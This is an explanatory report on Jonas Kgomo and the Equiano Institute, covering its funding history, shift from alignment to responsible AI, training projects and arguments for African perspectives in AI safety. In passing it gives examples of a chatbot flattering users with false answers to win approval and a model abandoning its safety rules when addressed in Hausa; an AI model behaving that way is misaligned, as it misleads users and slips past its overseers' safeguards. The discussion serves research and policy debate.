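# Jonas Kgomo and the Equiano Institute: AI safety and governance research for Africa

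## Who is Jonas Kgomo, and what is the Equiano Institute?

Jonas Kgomo is a research engineer who founded and directs the Equiano Institute, a small research group working on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa. By 2023 he was presenting the group publicly, at first as a laboratory that would train African researchers in AI alignment. The institute now lists its address as Nairobi, and its most recent project deals with the working conditions of Kenyans who label data and moderate content for AI companies.

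AI safety is the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, from everyday malfunctions to catastrophe. AI alignment is the part of it concerned with making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend and value. A chatbot that flatters its users with false answers because its training rewarded approval has an alignment problem. If thieves break into a hospital's chatbot and copy patient records, that is a safety problem but mostly not an alignment one. AI governance means the laws, policies, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI.

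People disagree about what "AI safety" should cover. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reproduces a very broad definition from the Global Center on AI Governance, which covers security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks from highly advanced systems. Under that definition, the pay of a data labeller in Nairobi could be a safety question, but it isn't one under a narrow definition limited to losing control of powerful systems. Equiano has worked on issues that fit the narrow definition and on others that fit only the broad one, so whether it counts as an "AI safety" group depends partly on the definition.

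### Kgomo's career

Kgomo has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Istanbul University and a master's in computer science from the University of Sussex. Kgomo has also worked on early-stage software companies and joined the 2022 cohort of Entrepreneur First, a programme for people who want to start companies. These details come from the team biographies in *AI Alignment Research Lab for Africa*, a funding appeal that Kgomo's group posted in 2023 on Manifund, a fundraising website for charitable projects.

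Before Equiano, Kgomo launched a journal of progress studies, a young field about why science, technology and living standards advance when and where they do. It was an overlay journal, which selects and reviews papers hosted elsewhere. According to his biography in Effective Altruism UCT's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance*, it covered subjects including morality, economics, science and technology. The biography also lists him as managing a mentorship programme at Cohere For AI, the AI company Cohere's research community, and doing independent research on AI safety and on language processing for African languages.

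Kgomo was the third of five authors on *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), a technical paper that came out of the Cohere community. It measured how well machine-learning code works when moved from one kind of chip to another. The team ran a little over 60 functions from each of three popular software libraries (PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX) on a GPU, the graphics chip that most AI researchers use, and on a TPU, Google's own AI chip. About 8% of the PyTorch functions failed wholly or partly on the GPU, compared with 44% on the TPU. Only 3% of the functions from JAX, which was designed with the TPU in mind, failed there. Of the PyTorch functions that did run on the TPU, 81.4% took more than ten times as long as on the GPU. The most heavily used functions did not transfer better than the others, though the team had expected them to.

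The numbers describe software from 2022 and 2023 and are now out of date. Kgomo signed the paper as a member of the Cohere community, not as head of Equiano, so it may not count as the institute's work. Its subject, the difficulties researchers face when they depart from the standard tools, is fairly close to one of Kgomo's current interests, AI diffusion, which is the spread of the technology across and within economies. The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds journalism, lists that interest in its current biography, *Jonas Kgomo*, along with governance, machine learning, scientific progress and the institutions that shape technology. It also reports that Kgomo is developing Fair Work Kenya, an initiative on the future of work in the age of AI.

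### Three names

The institute's earliest name on record is Equiano Research Lab. Kgomo used it in 2023 at IndabaX South Africa, a national machine-learning meeting, where he surveyed AI safety in Africa at a workshop on AI safety and governance. The workshop was held by Effective Altruism UCT, a student society at the University of Cape Town. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has put a lot of money into AI safety. The society introduced the lab as a new, grassroots organization with the mission of training young Africans to take part in alignment and governance research.

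In his Manifund appeal of the same year, Kgomo called the group the "Equiano Project" and described it as "a new AI research lab that will be located in Africa". About a month after launching the appeal, he used the third name, "Equiano Institute", in a comment. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how international rankings score African countries' preparedness for AI, lists three of its six authors, Kgomo, Dorcas Nyamwaya and Richard Ngamita, at "Equiano Institute, Nairobi, Kenya".

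The Equiano Institute is not connected with the Equiano Project, a British debating forum on race, culture and politics founded in August 2020, or with Equiano, Google's undersea internet cable.

### What the founders set out to do

The 2023 appeal is the fullest statement of the original plan. It set six goals:

- to train AI safety scholars in Africa, through courses, research placements and mentoring;
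- to develop "indigenous interpretable models" (AI systems built for African needs whose workings people can understand), along with policy frameworks and work on AI's economic impact;
- to open up AI safety research to people in emerging markets, through partnerships with universities, governments and companies;
- to advance mechanistic interpretability, which means tracing which internal parts of a model produce a given output, and to adapt it to African models and data sets, which are often small and noisy;
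- to equip "Equiano Scholars" for technical alignment and policy work;
- to study what AI might do to productivity and jobs across African economies.

These goals overlap considerably. The first and fifth are both training, and the sixth repeats the economic half of the second. Together they amount to a training scheme, a technical programme, and a policy and economics programme, linked by a network of partners. That is still a lot for a group with no staff budget. The technical programme was to concentrate on low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training or testing AI systems.

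Manifund asks every applicant how the project could do harm. The founders thought misuse very unlikely, but wrote that somebody might use their research to identify the people technology discriminates against and then widen the disparities. The answer is telling because the group called itself an alignment lab, and most alignment researchers would worry instead about speeding up the development of dangerous systems.

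The team had four members, including Kgomo. Joel Christoph was a doctoral researcher in economics at the European University Institute and a former research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Claude Formanek was a research engineer at the AI company InstaDeep and was writing a doctorate at Cape Town on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. JJ Balisanyuka-Smith had studied cognitive science and mathematics at Swarthmore College and worked on early research at Cohere.

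The two advisers were better known in the field. Tyna Eloundou, a researcher at OpenAI, had published on how large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) might affect the labour market. Cecil Abungu worked with AI:FAR, a Cambridge research programme on AI risk, studying how AI could lead to extreme inequality and concentrated power. By May 2025 Abungu was a doctoral student at Cambridge and had co-written *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025), a case for training African experts in the subject. Neither the appeal nor Kgomo's later updates describe what the advisers did for Equiano.

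### Money

The founders asked for $120,000 to pay for salaries, research costs, equipment, conferences and outreach. They raised $2,450, about 2% of it.

Manifund's staff compare it to Kickstarter. Anyone can post a public proposal with a minimum sum and a deadline, and Manifund pays out only if donors' offers together reach the minimum in time. Its staff also check that each project is legitimate, legal and in keeping with the charity's mission. Manifund also runs "regranting", in which a donor gives a budget to individuals who decide where the money goes. The first round had 14 of these regrantors, with between $50,000 and $400,000 each. Manifund sought AI safety and AI governance proposals for that round from people requesting $1,000 to $200,000, and Equiano's request appeared to fit these criteria well.

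The appeal nearly raised nothing. On the last day before it lapsed, Kgomo wrote to four possible funders by name, and none of the three who replied there offered money. Joel Becker and Gavriel Kleinwaks both said they knew too little about the area to judge. Anton Makiievskyi said that training African safety scholars was the one goal that might have a large effect, but that scholarships or targeted outreach would probably achieve it better than a laboratory. Kgomo agreed, and replied that the group had so far been doing outreach and community building, on the model of volunteer efforts such as Masakhane, a network for African language processing. Makiievskyi seems to have been right about the form the work should take, as Equiano went on to run a fellowship and some working groups, which don't need a building.

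The offers fell short of the $1,000 minimum, so Manifund turned them down. Rachel Weinberg of Manifund then spoke to Kgomo, reopened the proposal and cut the minimum to $500, which let the donations through. One donor, Vincent Weisser, gave $400.

One of Manifund's founders estimated in 2023 that $10,000 would pay a grantee for one or two months. At that rate, $2,450 would cover a week or two, though it would last longer at a Nairobi salary. By November 2026, Manifund had funded 520 projects with $18 million, an average of roughly $35,000 each, though a few large grants probably raise that figure.

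Equiano may have had some funding before this. Kgomo tagged Leopold Aschenbrenner and Linchuan Zhang in a comment as people "who have regranted us before Manifund", but gave no amounts or dates. The founders wrote "We are currently not funded" under the heading of other funding. This is consistent with the comment if the earlier grants had run out.

Volunteers did the work instead. Thirty days after the appeal launched, Kgomo reported that more than 40 researchers had joined, including a few high school students, and that most of those on the lab's research projects came from Meta, MIT, Harvard, OpenAI and Cornell. In about spring 2024, after another Manifund user asked about the lab's progress, he wrote that all of its research was still voluntary and asked for money to pay contributors. Diallo and colleagues likewise declared no funding for their paper.

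### From alignment lab to "responsible AI"

Kgomo's group has described itself differently over time. In 2023 it used the word "alignment". In its 2024 update it called itself "a responsible AI research lab for Africa and the Global South". "Responsible AI" usually refers to work on fairness, transparency and accountability in systems already in use, and the "Global South" means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The Civic Tech Field Guide (2024), a directory of technology projects with a public purpose, describes the lab similarly but adds that it researches "technical alignment and governance". Kgomo's current biography calls the institute a research organisation "focused on AI and technological development in Africa" and does not mention safety or alignment.

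The group may have drifted from its founding subject, or it may be describing itself differently to different audiences. Some change of vocabulary is to be expected, since Manifund's donors care about AI safety and the Pulitzer Center's programme is about accountability. But the projects changed too, as the plan for interpretability research on African models gave way to policy papers, training for diplomats and labour rights. Still, the change was smaller than the difference in labels would suggest. Economic impact was among the goals from the start, and in 2023 Kgomo was already describing technical alignment research as a way of reducing "disparities, bias and suffering". The Pulitzer Center was still using the old label in December 2025, in a picture caption that read "Equiano Institute AI Safety Research Lab".

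### The institute in 2026

The institute was still active in September 2026, on a small scale. Most of the evidence for this comes from one project, "Fair Work for AI Kenya". In December 2025 the Pulitzer Center (2025) named it as one of 13 winners, from 160 applicants, of a "microgrant" for work on AI accountability. The announcement did not include the amount. The project was due to run in Nairobi from October 2025 to May 2026. It would use published investigations of AI labour to teach data workers, students, civil society groups and regulators, and would end with an issue brief.

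The institute's own account of the project, the Pulitzer Center's *From Invisible Labor to Worker-Led AI Accountability in Kenya* (2026), appeared on 2 September 2026. It describes a workshop with researchers, a labour organiser and a data journalist, a session at London Data Week, and a website. The grant paid for coordination, materials and participants' access, among other things. The account describes no finished issue brief. It lists a "short policy memo" among the next steps, along with a guide for workers on the risks and rights of AI data work and another round table. The institute calls this a "possible next phase" and names no funder for it.

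It is unclear who else works at Equiano now. Nyamwaya and Ngamita, who shared the Nairobi affiliation in 2024, were not on the 2023 founding team, and the Pulitzer Center names only Kgomo at the institute. The appeal is still up on Manifund, where the 2024 update was the latest as of February 2026.

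## Why does Kgomo say AI safety needs African perspectives?

Kgomo made his case most clearly in a short Manifund comment replying to Anton Makiievskyi, the funder who doubted that Africa needed an AI safety laboratory. He wrote that global inclusion in AI development had proved limited, and "hence opinions represented by the models are less similar to participants in Africa". He also reported seeing failure modes (characteristic ways a system goes wrong) that are "unique to Africa". The institute has since added two related claims, that local conditions make AI failures worse and that safety research needs fieldwork. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

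### Whose opinions do the models reflect?

For the claim about opinions, Kgomo linked to an interactive map that accompanies *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They put the questions to one Anthropic model and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. For each country, they compared these probabilities with the shares of people who had chosen each answer, then averaged the results over all the questions.

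Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of percentages lie. Suppose that 70% of a country answers yes and 30% no, while the model gives yes 95% and no 5%. The calculation starts from the midpoint between the two, 82.5% and 17.5%, and works out how far each side diverges from it:

- country: 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.825) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.175) ≈ 0.067
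- model: 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.825) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.175) ≈ 0.103

The average of the two is 0.085. Its square root, 0.29, is the distance, so the similarity is about 0.71. Identical answers would score 1, and answers with no overlap would score 0.

The same model would score about 0.39 against a country where 70% said no, which is how the measure should work. But it would score only 0.55 against a country split evenly. A very confident model therefore looks unlike any divided country, so a low score is partly a sign of overconfidence. Durmus and colleagues noticed something similar when they asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while about 83% of Russians and 41% of Americans chose that answer.

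Overall, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The main text doesn't single out any African country, so Kgomo's statement about Africa is based on the map. When the team asked the model how someone from a named country would answer, the results shifted towards that country, though the new answers sometimes reflected a stereotype. Answering as a Russian, the model gave a 73.9% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, a view that about 31% of Russians held. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the answers closer to those of speakers of those languages.

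That comparison covered one model in 2023. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) extends it to seven models and criticises the original method, because the probabilities a model assigns to its next word are a poorly calibrated guide to its opinions. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) supports the general pattern, with models closer to "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. On one statement, Kenya was the furthest from the model's answer. The model disagreed with the statement, as did 77% of Singaporeans but only 23% of Kenyans. The study counts Singapore and Japan as WEIRD, so "Western" doesn't quite describe the models' leaning.

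Researchers now have better African data than Kgomo had. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, includes 213 questions from Afrobarometer, which surveyed 1,200 to 2,400 people in each of 39 countries. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and has Egypt, Kenya and Morocco among its 13 countries. But it uses English for Kenya and Arabic for the other two, so it doesn't test the models in Swahili or any other language native to sub-Saharan Africa.

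Kgomo is probably right about the direction of the bias, but the inference he draws with "hence" is less certain. Durmus and colleagues thought the likely cause was training text mostly in English and human feedback mostly from North Americans, which is close to Kgomo's explanation, but they left the detailed analysis to later work. Showing that a model's opinions are unrepresentative also doesn't show that the model is unsafe. Durmus and colleagues worried that models might spread a dominant worldview, but took no position on how closely a model should match each country. One of their survey questions was whether men make better business executives than women, and a model that agreed with the local majority on that wouldn't necessarily be safer.

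### Inclusion without power

Kgomo cites Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021), who argue in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* that Western companies have brought people from poorer countries into AI mostly in low-level roles, and that adding more people in those roles won't reduce inequality. They argue that who leads the work and who profits from it need to change.

Chan and colleagues' main example is data labelling. Workers at Samasource, a labelling company that relied on low-wage labour in places such as sub-Saharan Africa, earned about $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019. Chan and colleagues accept that $8 may be a living wage in some areas, but they object that the work teaches few technical skills, leads to no better job and gives the labellers no say in what they help to build. They see it as a continuation of colonial extraction, with data in place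 of minerals.

Research laboratories are the other example. Chan and colleagues cite a Georgetown University count of 62 AI labs belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The United States had 32% of these labs but 68% of their staff, so the average American lab had more than four times as many people as the average foreign one. Only four of the labs were in Africa.

Chan and colleagues want labellers to be able to move into building models, and local people to have management jobs. They also suggest that governments support domestic AI industries, as South Korea once protected its manufacturers, though they admit that such policies can fail where the state lacks money or skilled people. They quote Masakhane, the African language-processing network that Kgomo took as a model, whose members object to being treated as "only data generators or consumers".

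The figures are old, and all four authors were working in North America, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The bigger problem for Kgomo's argument is that the paper is mainly about wealth and power. It relates to safety where it discusses ignorance of local conditions. For instance, image-recognition models identified bridegrooms less accurately in photographs from Ethiopia and Pakistan than in American ones. This is a good reason to have Africans leading AI research, but it doesn't show how much safer the results would be.

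The argument is also slightly awkward for Equiano. Some of the researchers on its first projects may well have been African, but most came from well-known American companies and universities that already dominate the field.

### Do African conditions make AI failures worse?

The institute's Ubuntu AI Working Group claims in its Civic Tech Field Guide entry that the social, political, cultural and infrastructural problems of the global south "can exacerbate AI failure modes". Kgomo's claim on Manifund is stronger, since a failure mode "unique to Africa" would not occur elsewhere, but he gave no example of one.

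*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test of both versions. Cecil Abungu was one of Equiano's two advisers in 2023. Safety evaluations test whether an AI system could cause harm, and most developers design theirs with rich countries in mind. Ireri and colleagues ask which severe risks these evaluations might miss in Africa.

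They count a harm as critical if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs a country 5% of its GDP. Leading AI companies instead use a fixed sum, typically hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's GDP but about 150% of Kenya's. For São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa, the 5% threshold is about $40 million. A disaster could therefore ruin several African countries without coming near the companies' threshold.

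A severe AI risk must also meet two conditions: amplification, meaning the harm would not have reached the threshold without advanced AI, and suddenness, meaning it arrives too fast for people and governments to cope in the ordinary way. Ireri and colleagues would class a thousand deaths spread over a decade as a societal impact because they would not be sudden.

They explain why location matters by dividing risk into a hazard, a vulnerability that lets the hazard do damage, and people's exposure to it. Their example is the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign, which began in 1955 and used much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions and failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but public health systems were weaker and more people were exposed.

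The same could happen with AI in medicine. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 the World Health Organization considers necessary. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. If a tool gives bad advice in an understaffed clinic, staff are presumably less likely to catch the mistake.

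This supports the working group's claim, although Ireri and colleagues mostly study the reverse effect. The working group worries that local conditions make AI failures worse, whereas amplification means that AI makes local dangers worse. For example, a militia could use a model to write ethnic incitement, which then spreads by radio and text message among people who cannot check it. Both effects could occur together.

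The stronger version of Kgomo's argument is unconvincing, at least for misalignment. Ireri and colleagues consider three possible sources of a misaligned goal: the mathematical procedure that trains a model, the model's architecture, and the data. The first two are the same everywhere. The data do differ, but the resulting failures are cases of "distributional shift", a mismatch between a model's training data and the inputs it receives in use, which can happen anywhere. Ireri and colleagues conclude that Africa is more likely to expose universal faults than to produce its own.

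That conclusion depends partly on what counts as a distinct failure. If a model stops following its safety rules only when someone writes to it in Hausa, the mechanism may be universal, but only Hausa speakers will run into the failure. Ireri and colleagues offer a framework and an argument, but no experiment in which a model passes a test under Western conditions and fails it under African ones. Such a result would help Kgomo's case more than anything else discussed here.

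### The case for fieldwork

In November 2024 the institute published "We need ethnographic AI safety studies". Joanna Wiaterek's list of publications credits it to her, Nitya Kuthiala and Kgomo. Ethnographers study people by spending time among them and observing what they do.

Wiaterek and Kuthiala developed a related argument in "Through the Praxis Lens" (February 2025), written with first author Yung-Hsuan Wu and two others. Their proposal, which is not evidence of Kgomo's own views, is for a "digital ethnographer" to work alongside the designers of an AI system throughout its life. Designers who consult users usually ask people who are easy to invite what a future system should do. The ethnographer would go to hard-to-reach communities and record how people there actually use the technology. The ethnographer would also study the developers, whose habits are difficult to see from outside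 because companies compete and keep their methods private.

Shared phones show why this could matter. Chan and colleagues mention research from India in which data attributed to one user came from several people sharing a device, which undermined standard measures of a system's fairness. Someone who had spent a week in the household would know about the sharing, which a benchmark would not reveal.

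The main difficulty is time. Ireri and colleagues warn that very localised evaluations may be more accurate but arrive too late to affect deployment decisions, and companies now replace their models every few months. Fieldwork seems better suited to facts that change slowly, such as who shares a phone or whether a nurse feels able to overrule a computer. Ireri and colleagues suggest dividing the work in a way that could use this knowledge, with AI specialists estimating what models will be able to do and African health officials and conflict analysts estimating the local consequences.

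### Catastrophic risk and everyday harm

Many people who worry about advanced AI would reply that the worst risks are the same everywhere. Makiievskyi came close to this view in a comment on Manifund, where his interest in African scholars depended on finding people for "AI notkilleveryoneism", a half-joking name for work on preventing AI from killing everyone. On this view, the field needs African talent, but where researchers come from doesn't change the problem they study.

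The objection seems right about extinction, which would not depend on a country's electricity supply. Kgomo answered "Agreed" and went on to the failure modes. The objection is much weaker for disasters that people survive, where hospitals, savings and competent government make a large difference. Wiaterek and colleagues expect advanced AI's impacts to be disproportionately severe in Africa for roughly this reason.

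Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa makes the opposite complaint in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). She separates model risks, which come from a system's capabilities, from deployment risks, which arise when institutions use it. Government AI safety institutes concentrate on model risks such as deception, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Orembo calls these concerns legitimate but thinks more ordinary systems are already threatening people's livelihoods. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and automated welfare decisions that people cannot appeal.

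Kgomo argues that a model can pass every safety evaluation and still do harm, because safety rules are designed for places that have courts, regulators and a free press. A company's transparency report is of little use where nobody can act on it. Kgomo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, since Africa's 54 countries can't each build their own.

Her distinction between the two kinds of risk is not always clear. She cites a UN scientific panel's finding that AI systems have mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides in languages that developers neglect, but this is a failure of the model that a laboratory could find by testing those languages. The welfare system without an appeal is a better example for her because no test of a model would reveal the harm. Ireri and colleagues' framework would probably leave out this harm too, because it is slow.

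Other researchers also find the AI safety field too narrow. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports a "complete absence" of attempts to address anti-Blackness and racial harm in the AI safety literature. This very strong claim depends on which papers count as safety literature. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues count job losses and the manipulation of public opinion among Africa's AI safety risks.

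African governments, however, seem to have the reverse imbalance. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of AI policy in Africa, finds that economic development dominates and that safety receives uneven, shallow attention, overwhelmingly focused on near-term harms. If so, an African group would fill a gap at home by working on long-term alignment and a gap abroad by working on deployment harms.

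Kgomo's statements fall between the two camps. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe four ways people handle the tension between AI safety and AI ethics: confronting the other side, ignoring it, working separately in peace, or looking for problems that both can work on. They favour the last, which they call "critical bridging", and it fits Kgomo best. He wants to use alignment research against disparities, bias and suffering, which combines the concerns of both sides, and in the Manifund comment he used the term "s-risk" for suffering.

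"S-risk" is an odd term to include in that list. It normally means a future with suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything in history, and the people who study it rarely have biased software in mind. Kgomo may have meant that present injustices could grow to that scale, or he may have used the term for any suffering that AI causes. The second reading seems likelier, since he listed disparities and bias first and did not describe any astronomical scenario. If so, the term comes from people concerned with catastrophic risk, but most of the harms he had in mind are closer to Orembo's.

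## What training and research has the institute carried out?

Kgomo has run Equiano as a "grassroots research lab", where volunteers join projects online and more experienced researchers guide them. On Manifund he said this approach had already worked in Africa, and gave Masakhane, the Deep Learning Indaba and Cohere For AI as examples. The Deep Learning Indaba is a yearly gathering of African machine-learning researchers and students. The IndabaX meeting where Kgomo presented his lab in 2023 is one of its national offshoots. People could find collaborators and mentors online through Cohere For AI.

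The model is cheap, and a student in Lusaka can take part without a visa. But volunteers tend to leave when they have paid work or exams, and nobody can make them finish a paper. Masakhane is the closest of the three to what Equiano was trying to do, because Cohere For AI had a company behind it and the Indaba is an event.

### The first month

In his 30-day update, Kgomo reported that the group had more than 40 researchers and five projects, each with roughly 3 to 10 people. Mentors who had doctorates or were working towards them led the projects. The group was organising a free online fellowship and was about to submit its first paper, on "Factored Cognition of LLMs using causal influence diagrams".

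Factored cognition means splitting a hard question into smaller ones, answering them separately and combining the answers. For example, one model could check a medical study's sample size, another could check its statistics, and a third could then judge whether the conclusion holds. Safety researchers are interested in this method because a person may be able to check each small step even when the answer is too hard to check as a whole. A causal influence diagram is a graph of an agent's decisions, the information it has, chance events and its goals, with arrows showing which of these affect others. Researchers use these diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do.

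Combining the two is a reasonable idea for a paper, and the most clearly alignment-focused project Kgomo has described. The paper does not seem to have appeared, at least under that description. Its title may have changed, or a conference may have rejected it. Kgomo later wrote that the institute had published peer-reviewed papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and at Data for Policy, but he didn't give their titles.

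The update is also odd as a report on training Africans, because most of the project researchers came from leading American companies and universities, where people already have access to good training. Some may have been Africans working abroad, and others may have joined to teach, which would make them very useful to a new lab. Kgomo did not say how many participants lived in Africa or how many were learning rather than mentoring, so the 40 researchers could have been part of a successful training scheme or of a research network with a few African students.

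### The fellowship

Kgomo named two collaborators on the fellowship, the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI) and BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety. He did not explain what either contributed. The collaboration could have been anything from joint teaching to using BlueDot's published reading lists.

According to a later update by Kgomo on Manifund, the fellowship had taken place by about spring 2024 and covered AI governance and technical alignment. The only outside record is the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *The AI Governance Fellowship* (2024), which gives 2024 as the founding year and lists the programme as active. The entry describes the aim as advancing "fairness and integrity" in AI across the Global South, with a focus on African nations, and does not mention alignment.

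The directory entry isn't really independent confirmation, because the wording "We are looking to collaborate with experts" suggests that the institute supplied the text. Neither the directory nor Kgomo's update includes a curriculum, the number of fellows or anything that a fellow wrote. The fellowship probably did take place, since a volunteer group could easily run a free online course, but how much anyone learned from it is unknown.

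### Training for UN diplomats

Kgomo's later update also says the institute helped the United Nations prepare for the Global Digital Compact by "consulting and training UN Diplomats". The compact is an international agreement on digital technology, including AI. World leaders adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future, according to the UNSDG's *Pact of the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*. The *Global Digital Compact* opens by calling for closing the digital divides between and within countries, and warns of new risks to humanity that nobody yet fully understands.

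Diplomats received AI training while their governments were negotiating the compact. The UN's training institute, UNITAR (2024), held a seminar in New York on 6 and 7 February 2024 for more than 60 participants from dozens of countries. It began with a primer on how AI works, then covered risks, a scenario exercise and ways to govern AI. UNITAR's partners were Costa Rica's mission to the UN and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Simon Institute staff led the teaching, and a Google DeepMind researcher came as a guest. UNITAR also gave three AI briefings in 2024, training more than 200 diplomats and officials.

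UNITAR doesn't mention Equiano in its accounts of either programme. Kgomo's claim could still be true, since the UN has many agencies and 193 member states, and a small group could easily have advised one delegation or taught a private session. But he gave no date, host or number of participants, so the claim is hard to check. His statement that the institute consults for the UN's development programme and its children's agency, UNICEF, is hard to check for the same reason, and "consult" could describe a long contract or a single call.

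### Two working groups

The institute calls its working groups "coalitions". Kgomo's update calls the first "The AI Working Group", while the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory, lists it as the Ubuntu AI Working Group. *Ubuntu* is a southern African idea, often summed up as "a person is a person through other people". The group covers access to data, governance and participation in AI development. The directory describes it as a collective of individuals and organisations but doesn't name them.

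The second, The Africa Oversight (TAO), was supposed to be more technical. It would evaluate AI systems in several ways and develop a framework of best practice for Africa. Kgomo said the overall goal was transparency and accountability where governments use AI. That would be valuable because a ministry that buys a system to screen welfare claims may have no staff who can test it. However, the update does not name a system that TAO had evaluated or a government that had asked for help. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Equiano Institute* (2024), an entry last modified in June 2025, lists the fellowship and the Ubuntu group as the institute's projects, but not TAO. TAO may have stalled early, or the institute may never have added it to the directory.

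### African languages and a "plural" benchmark

In the update, under the heading "Open-Source Projects", Kgomo wrote that the institute was helping OpenAI develop multilingual models that would work better in African languages. He did not name the languages or say how the work was divided. OpenAI kept its main language models closed at the time, so "open-source" presumably refers to data or tests. Volunteers could help most by translating questions and judging answers, because they speak the languages and OpenAI has the computers.

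Kgomo hoped that the language work would become part of government services. He pointed to Nigeria's launch of a multilingual language model and to a Microsoft initiative in Kenya that included models for Swahili and English. Government use gives the language work a direct safety purpose, because a chatbot that answers questions about benefits or vaccines reliably in English but poorly in Hausa will mislead the people least able to check its answers.

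The institute was also building what Kgomo called "a more Plural MMLU". MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to medicine and law. The questions are in English, and several subjects focus on the United States, such as US history and US foreign policy.

Translation fixes only part of this. A question about the American constitution, translated into Swahili, tests whether a model can read Swahili but not whether it knows anything about Kenya's constitution. A plural version could add questions from African syllabuses, laws and medical practice, which would be laborious but fairly straightforward. Kgomo seems to have wanted something more ambitious, because he called the project a "normative approach" that would capture differences between languages and cultures. That suggests questions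 whose best answer depends on where they are asked, such as who should inherit a family's land.

Such questions are much harder to score because somebody has to decide which answer counts as correct for each community, and people within a community disagree. The survey evidence on model opinions has the same problem, since matching the local majority isn't always desirable. A benchmark could report how well a model describes the range of local views instead of picking one correct answer, but it would then measure something quite different from MMLU.

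Kgomo listed the benchmark among the institute's next steps in 2024, so it was still a plan. Others still saw a gap the following year, when *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposed test suites for more than 25 African languages as part of an early warning system for AI harms. Joanna Wiaterek, one of the paper's 25 authors, gave the Equiano Institute as her affiliation. Kgomo was not an author, and the paper doesn't list each author's contribution, but it is one of the few publicly available pieces of research with the institute's name on it.

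### Would scholarships have worked better?

Makiievskyi valued the plan to train African safety scholars but preferred scholarships or targeted outreach over a lab. Kgomo agreed that training was the main part of the project and said he wanted to search more broadly for talent. He accepted most of the objection by defending the grassroots approach as "less intensive than launching a lab". They still disagreed about whether to pay a few people well or bring in many unpaid participants.

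The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026, is a test of the first option. It paid people to study how AI systems and humans can cooperate, among other subjects. AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit, ran it with money and research guidance from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places, with $3,000 a month, accommodation and flights. More than 1,000 people applied, according to the organisers' appeal for donations, Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Ten of them took part.

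The fellowship's results are much easier to see than Equiano's. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, and describes several projects. Omer Abead built a framework for testing whether AI agents can tell when they should share private information with one another. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low made a tool to explore whether agents can represent people's views faithfully in a debate. The fellows' research posters are public. The foundation paid for the programme, so it isn't a neutral judge of its success, and it is too early to know how many fellows will stay in the field.

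Most of the fellows were probably not African, however. The foundation lists eight countries of origin: South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. If each fellow counts towards one country, the six countries outside Africa took at least six of the ten places, leaving at most four for Africans. That fits the promise in *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an AI-written listing on an effective altruism website, that at least 30% of fellows would come from South Africa. The organisers wanted to open a path for African researchers, but they also wanted to make Cape Town a global hub and to help foreigners who struggle to get British or American visas, so many places would naturally go to people from elsewhere.

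The Cape Town fellowship was also expensive by Equiano's standards. Each place cost about $20,500, so the $2,450 that Equiano raised would have paid for roughly a week and a half of one fellow's stay. The full $120,000 that Kgomo asked for would have covered almost six fellows. The Cape Town organisers had money for six at one point and thought that was too few, because fellows learn a lot from each other. So it's unfair to blame the grassroots model for all of the difference in output.

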